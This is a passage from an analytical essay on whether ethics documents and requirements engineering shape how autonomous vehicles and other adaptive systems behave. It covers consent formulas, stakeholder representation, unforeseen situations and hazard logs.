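This flexibility is partly deliberate, because a standard for many countries and products can't set every distance. But it makes compliance weak evidence of acceptable behaviour, so a regulator would also need to examine the requirements the process produced.

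### Do the documents determine behaviour?

Critics could object that a company can write an admirable ethics case without changing the car it builds. Porter and colleagues discuss a similar objection from Munn, who argues that ethical principles for AI are vague, disconnected from engineering practice and unenforceable. They reply that their template defines its terms and requires developers to address trade-offs explicitly, and that such principles increasingly influence regulation. The influence on regulation matters most, because a regulator who can refuse approval gives the company a reason to take the ethics case seriously.

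Even a sincere company can lose something between its intentions and its software. Silva Junior and colleagues describe one goal of the body sensor system as restricting monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised. Their formula for it is

for every sensor s: (ConsentStatus = Full and s is not authorised) ⇒ do not monitor s

As printed, the formula restricts monitoring only when the patient has given full consent. It doesn't protect a patient who has consented only to partial tracking, although she needs protection most. Other rules in the system may cover her, but this formula doesn't express the goal stated beside it, which is a small example of the semantic gap the document is meant to close. A program that looks for conflicts wouldn't necessarily detect the problem, because a rule that is too weak may not contradict anything.

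Menon and Alexander expected such problems. They want developers to compare the vehicle's design and behaviour with its stated ethics, count anything left unspecified as a gap, and either reduce each gap as far as reasonably practicable or justify it. For this, developers need testable requirements, such as leaving cyclists 1.5 m of space. Rakow and colleagues would also use the conflicts they find as test cases.

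A document can therefore strongly influence behaviour if it turns a value into a measurable requirement and then a test, and if the developer has to fix any car that fails the test. The Risk Management Core comes closest, although even its example uses the word "reliably" without saying how to measure it. The ethics case covers more kinds of harm but is less directly connected to the software. For instance, people could agree that a robotaxi service was fair to cyclists as a group without deciding how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

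### Whose values go into the documents?

When the people at risk are absent from a negotiation, it can produce requirements that some of them might object to. In the negotiation over the body sensors, a patient who switched to partial tracking had asked the system to record less, but the engineer and the two experts kept the sensors running and protected her identity instead. Some patients would find that reasonable, especially if switching off the sensors made the system fail. Others might object to being recorded at all, even without their names attached. Silva Junior and colleagues recommend involving many kinds of stakeholders, but list no patient among the participants in this session.

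A developer can't consult everyone a car might endanger, but cyclists' groups and parents can speak for some of them. Porter and colleagues also accept that trustworthy regulators may consent on people's behalf when asking everyone is impractical. However, Londoners and the national government are already disputing whether a regulator represents the people who live with the cars.

Defenders of ethics cases can reply that the definition of "acceptable" doesn't depend entirely on who attends the meeting. If a plan puts cyclists at greater risk and gives them nothing in return, they could reasonably reject it even if every participant approved. If the company publishes its written argument, an absent cyclist can make that objection later, which is an advantage over a private choice of weights. But somebody still has to decide which objections are reasonable. A taxi driver who rejects retraining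 as inadequate might be protecting a privilege or making a fair complaint, and the template has no test for telling which.

The list of affected people has no natural end either. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include the miners who extract a car's raw materials, the workers who label images for its software and the future generations affected by its environmental damage. Including them all could make the analysis unmanageable, but leaving them out could hide serious harm. Most of these people face no danger from the car's driving, so a developer could consider them when deciding whether to build the service and leave them out of the requirements for overtaking.

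### Situations nobody foresaw

All these methods start with situations that developers can imagine or software can find in a model. Salem and colleagues note that their revised specification removes the danger at the crossing within a catalogue of two scenarios, and they don't claim that their framework can make a catalogue complete. Software cannot find a conflict over splashing water in a model that represents cyclists only by position and speed.

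*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* argues that developers can't settle ethical choices by writing better rules in advance, because people disagree and their expectations change. In its example of an environmental monitoring drone, how much disturbance to wildlife people will accept may depend on the season, and privacy matters more near houses than in a nature reserve. The paper therefore recommends "ethical meta-requirements", which specify how the system must learn people's preferences, detect conflicts and negotiate solutions while it operates. Safety rules and laws would remain fixed limits.

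This seems reasonable for a drone that can change next week's flight path after residents complain. It is much less suitable for a car that has half a second to react to a child, or is about to overtake a cyclist who cannot negotiate with it. The paper sets out a research agenda and tests no system. Its meta-requirements would also contain ethical commitments, because developers must decide whose preferences the system collects and how much each person's count. The paper recognises that the choice of participants is an ethical question.

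Rakow and colleagues propose instead that unforeseen conflicts be handed to a person. That works only if the car recognises the conflict in time. A car that cannot detect a cyclist's fear will not recognise a conflict and will pass her as usual. She could complain afterwards, but if the car recorded only its speed and distance from her, developers might not be able to tell what had frightened her. They could then start recording the light and the road surface, and look for a pattern in later complaints.

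People who favour written records can accept that nobody will foresee every situation, because records also help after something has gone wrong. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who stepped out just before a crossing. Investigators could check whether the situation was in the hazard log. If it wasn't, the developers need to find out what else they missed. If it was, the log should show that they knew about the danger and judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the injured person could ask them to justify that decision.
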